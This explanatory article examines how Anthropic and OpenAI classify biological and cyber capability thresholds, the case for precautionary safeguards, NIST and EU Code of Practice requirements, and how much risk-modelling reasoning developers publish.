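A single exercise can produce evidence of both higher and lower risk. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes an Anthropic model report that includes an exercise on bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the work participants did with Opus 5.5 would have taken 8.4 working days to reproduce without the model. For Mythos 5.2, in November, the estimate was 15 days. However, no participant's report up to then had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

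The time saved suggests that the models are very useful, but the resulting plans would probably fail, judging by their feasibility scores. Feasibility matters more for CB-2, because a team that replaces a specialist with a model needs work that succeeds. Neither figure measures uplift directly, since graders guessed how long the work would have taken without AI, and no comparison group working without AI was reported. Most participants said they could not have finished within the 16 hours without Mythos 5.2, but people often misjudge what they could have done without a tool they used.

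thezvi agrees that neither the evidence nor the modest improvement justified a CB-2 verdict for Mythos 5.2. He objects that Anthropic hasn't made clear what result would justify one. Gekker and colleagues recommend agreeing on that before anyone sees the scores, and Anthropic did so for its virology protocol trial. For CB-2 as a whole, it relies on a judgement about many kinds of evidence. Anthropic's defence is that the best tests change too quickly for it to specify them far in advance.

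Testers who compare each model with the previous one can also easily overlook small improvements that accumulate. The baseline for CB-2 stays fixed at 2023, but testers may still miss the point at which those improvements together let a model replace an expert. Anthropic's list of disqualifying weaknesses offers some protection if the company rechecks each weakness rather than just comparing overall scores.

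The outside evaluators METR and Frontier Design also tested Opus 5.5 before release, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). In the summary of its safety report, Anthropic cites external testing to support its verdict on automated AI research, but not its verdict on biological risk.

The verdict affected users less than the definitions might suggest, because Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as its Fable models despite placing it below CB-2. Blocking a wider range of uses is also the main step that Anthropic's policy prescribes above CB-2. Some of the right protections would therefore be in place even if the company had wrongly placed the model below the threshold.

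Anthropic offers its strongest models in two versions with different safeguards. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), everyone can use Fable, which has strong biological and cybersecurity safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos, which is the same model with fewer restrictions. This preserves more of the benefit for defenders than refusing everybody would, but it depends on the company's ability to vet applicants.

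### Acting when the danger can't be ruled out

Anthropic judged that the evidence suggested Opus 5.5's capability was below CB-2. Developers have sometimes used a lower standard of proof and added safeguards because they could not show that a model was below a threshold.

In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user, as High capability in biology and chemistry and activated the corresponding safeguards. It did so without definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. Anthropic had made a similar decision about Claude Opus 4 two months earlier, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025).

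The reasoning is sound if missing a danger would be much worse than raising a false alarm. Suppose releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would do 50 times as much harm as putting unnecessary safeguards on a harmless one. If the safeguards worked perfectly, they would be worth adding even to a model that was probably harmless, as long as the chance that it was dangerous exceeded one in 51, or about 2%.

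OpenAI has since applied the same reasoning to cybersecurity. In August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its model Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused the work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, before making a final classification. On September 1, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

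The precaution was therefore justified in that case, but one case doesn't show how often such precautions are necessary. Developers can also learn whether a precaution was needed faster in cybersecurity, where tests come much closer to real attacks. In biology, a precautionary classification may last for years without anyone learning whether it was correct.

Readers may therefore mistake a precautionary label for a finding that the model crossed the threshold, and the developer has less reason to pay for a better test once the safeguards are in place. The standard also leaves room for judgement, because testers can almost never rule out a danger completely and a company has to decide how much remaining doubt is enough to act on. Anthropic activated the next level of protection for Opus 4 because of its doubts, but with Mythos 5.1 it acknowledged uncertainty and still placed the model below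 CB-2. It could reasonably have thought the remaining doubt was smaller for Mythos 5.1, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic didn't state a probability.

A developer can also base a classification on what it expects to happen. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing of November 10 in which Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, which concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, in its safety report on Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the safety report covers a single model, while the filing is about the direction of the company's research.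 thezvi disputes the verdict on Mythos 5.2, citing a METR estimate that AI was already speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9.

It is risky to wait until a model shows a dangerous capability before acting when models improve quickly and good safeguards take months to build. But a decision based on a forecast depends even more on the developer's own judgement and gives outsiders less to test.

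### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance covers more of the path from capability to harm than most thresholds do. In January 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the second public draft of its voluntary guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1). NIST asks developers to anticipate who might misuse a model and for what purpose, measure that risk, manage it before deployment and watch for misuse afterwards. It also asks them to plan how to manage the risk of theft and to publish suitable information about what they have done.

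The second draft gives more weight to marginal risk than the first and includes separate guidance for chemical and biological misuse. It follows the same sequence of steps as Gekker and colleagues but leaves developers to decide how much risk is acceptable.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has more legal weight, because companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, developers of models that could pose "systemic" risks, which include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, must test the models and write scenarios of how the harm could happen. They must use these scenarios to build a risk model with state-of-the-art methods, then estimate the probability and severity of the harm.

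The Code allows the estimate to be a number, a score or a description in words, so a developer with a good enough method could comply without producing anything like Righetti's yearly probability. The Code also requires developers to define measurable tiers of risk based on capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Adding estimates of risk to these tiers is optional. A developer must therefore model the risk and estimate its probability, but can still judge whether the risk is acceptable using a capability threshold much like CB-1 or High.

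Companies have started to match their policies to these rules. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit the Code and California's law on frontier AI (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI still bases its decisions on the *Preparedness Framework*, so most of the questions about how the company defines High and Critical also apply to the newer document.

### How much of the reasoning developers publish

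*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 review, assessed twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. Their overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. OpenAI scored 9% for its risk-modelling methodology, and one company scored 0% for defining a method of risk modelling.

The 9% is a grade for OpenAI's published framework, not an estimate of how much of the risk the company has analysed. OpenAI requires a causal pathway before it tracks a category, and its report on Astra lists lack of laboratory skill as one of the main barriers for novices. Some of its threat modelling therefore appears outside the framework, and it may have done more in private. But a reader of the framework can't follow the steps from a novice's first attempt to thousands of deaths, or see which of those steps the High threshold is meant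 to represent.

Some secrecy is justified, but a company could still publish the kind of actor, the barrier in general terms, the baseline and the size of effect it would count as significant. Righetti does this for his three barriers without describing how to overcome them. Publishing a rough range for the risk at each threshold would also help, even if the company still based its decisions on capability.

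Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. It would prefer third parties to decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether that case is adequate. In its policy, Anthropic promises at least one outside review when a Risk Report covers models that have crossed the AI research threshold and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need. Crossing CB-1 or CB-2 does not automatically trigger a review, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request one at any time.
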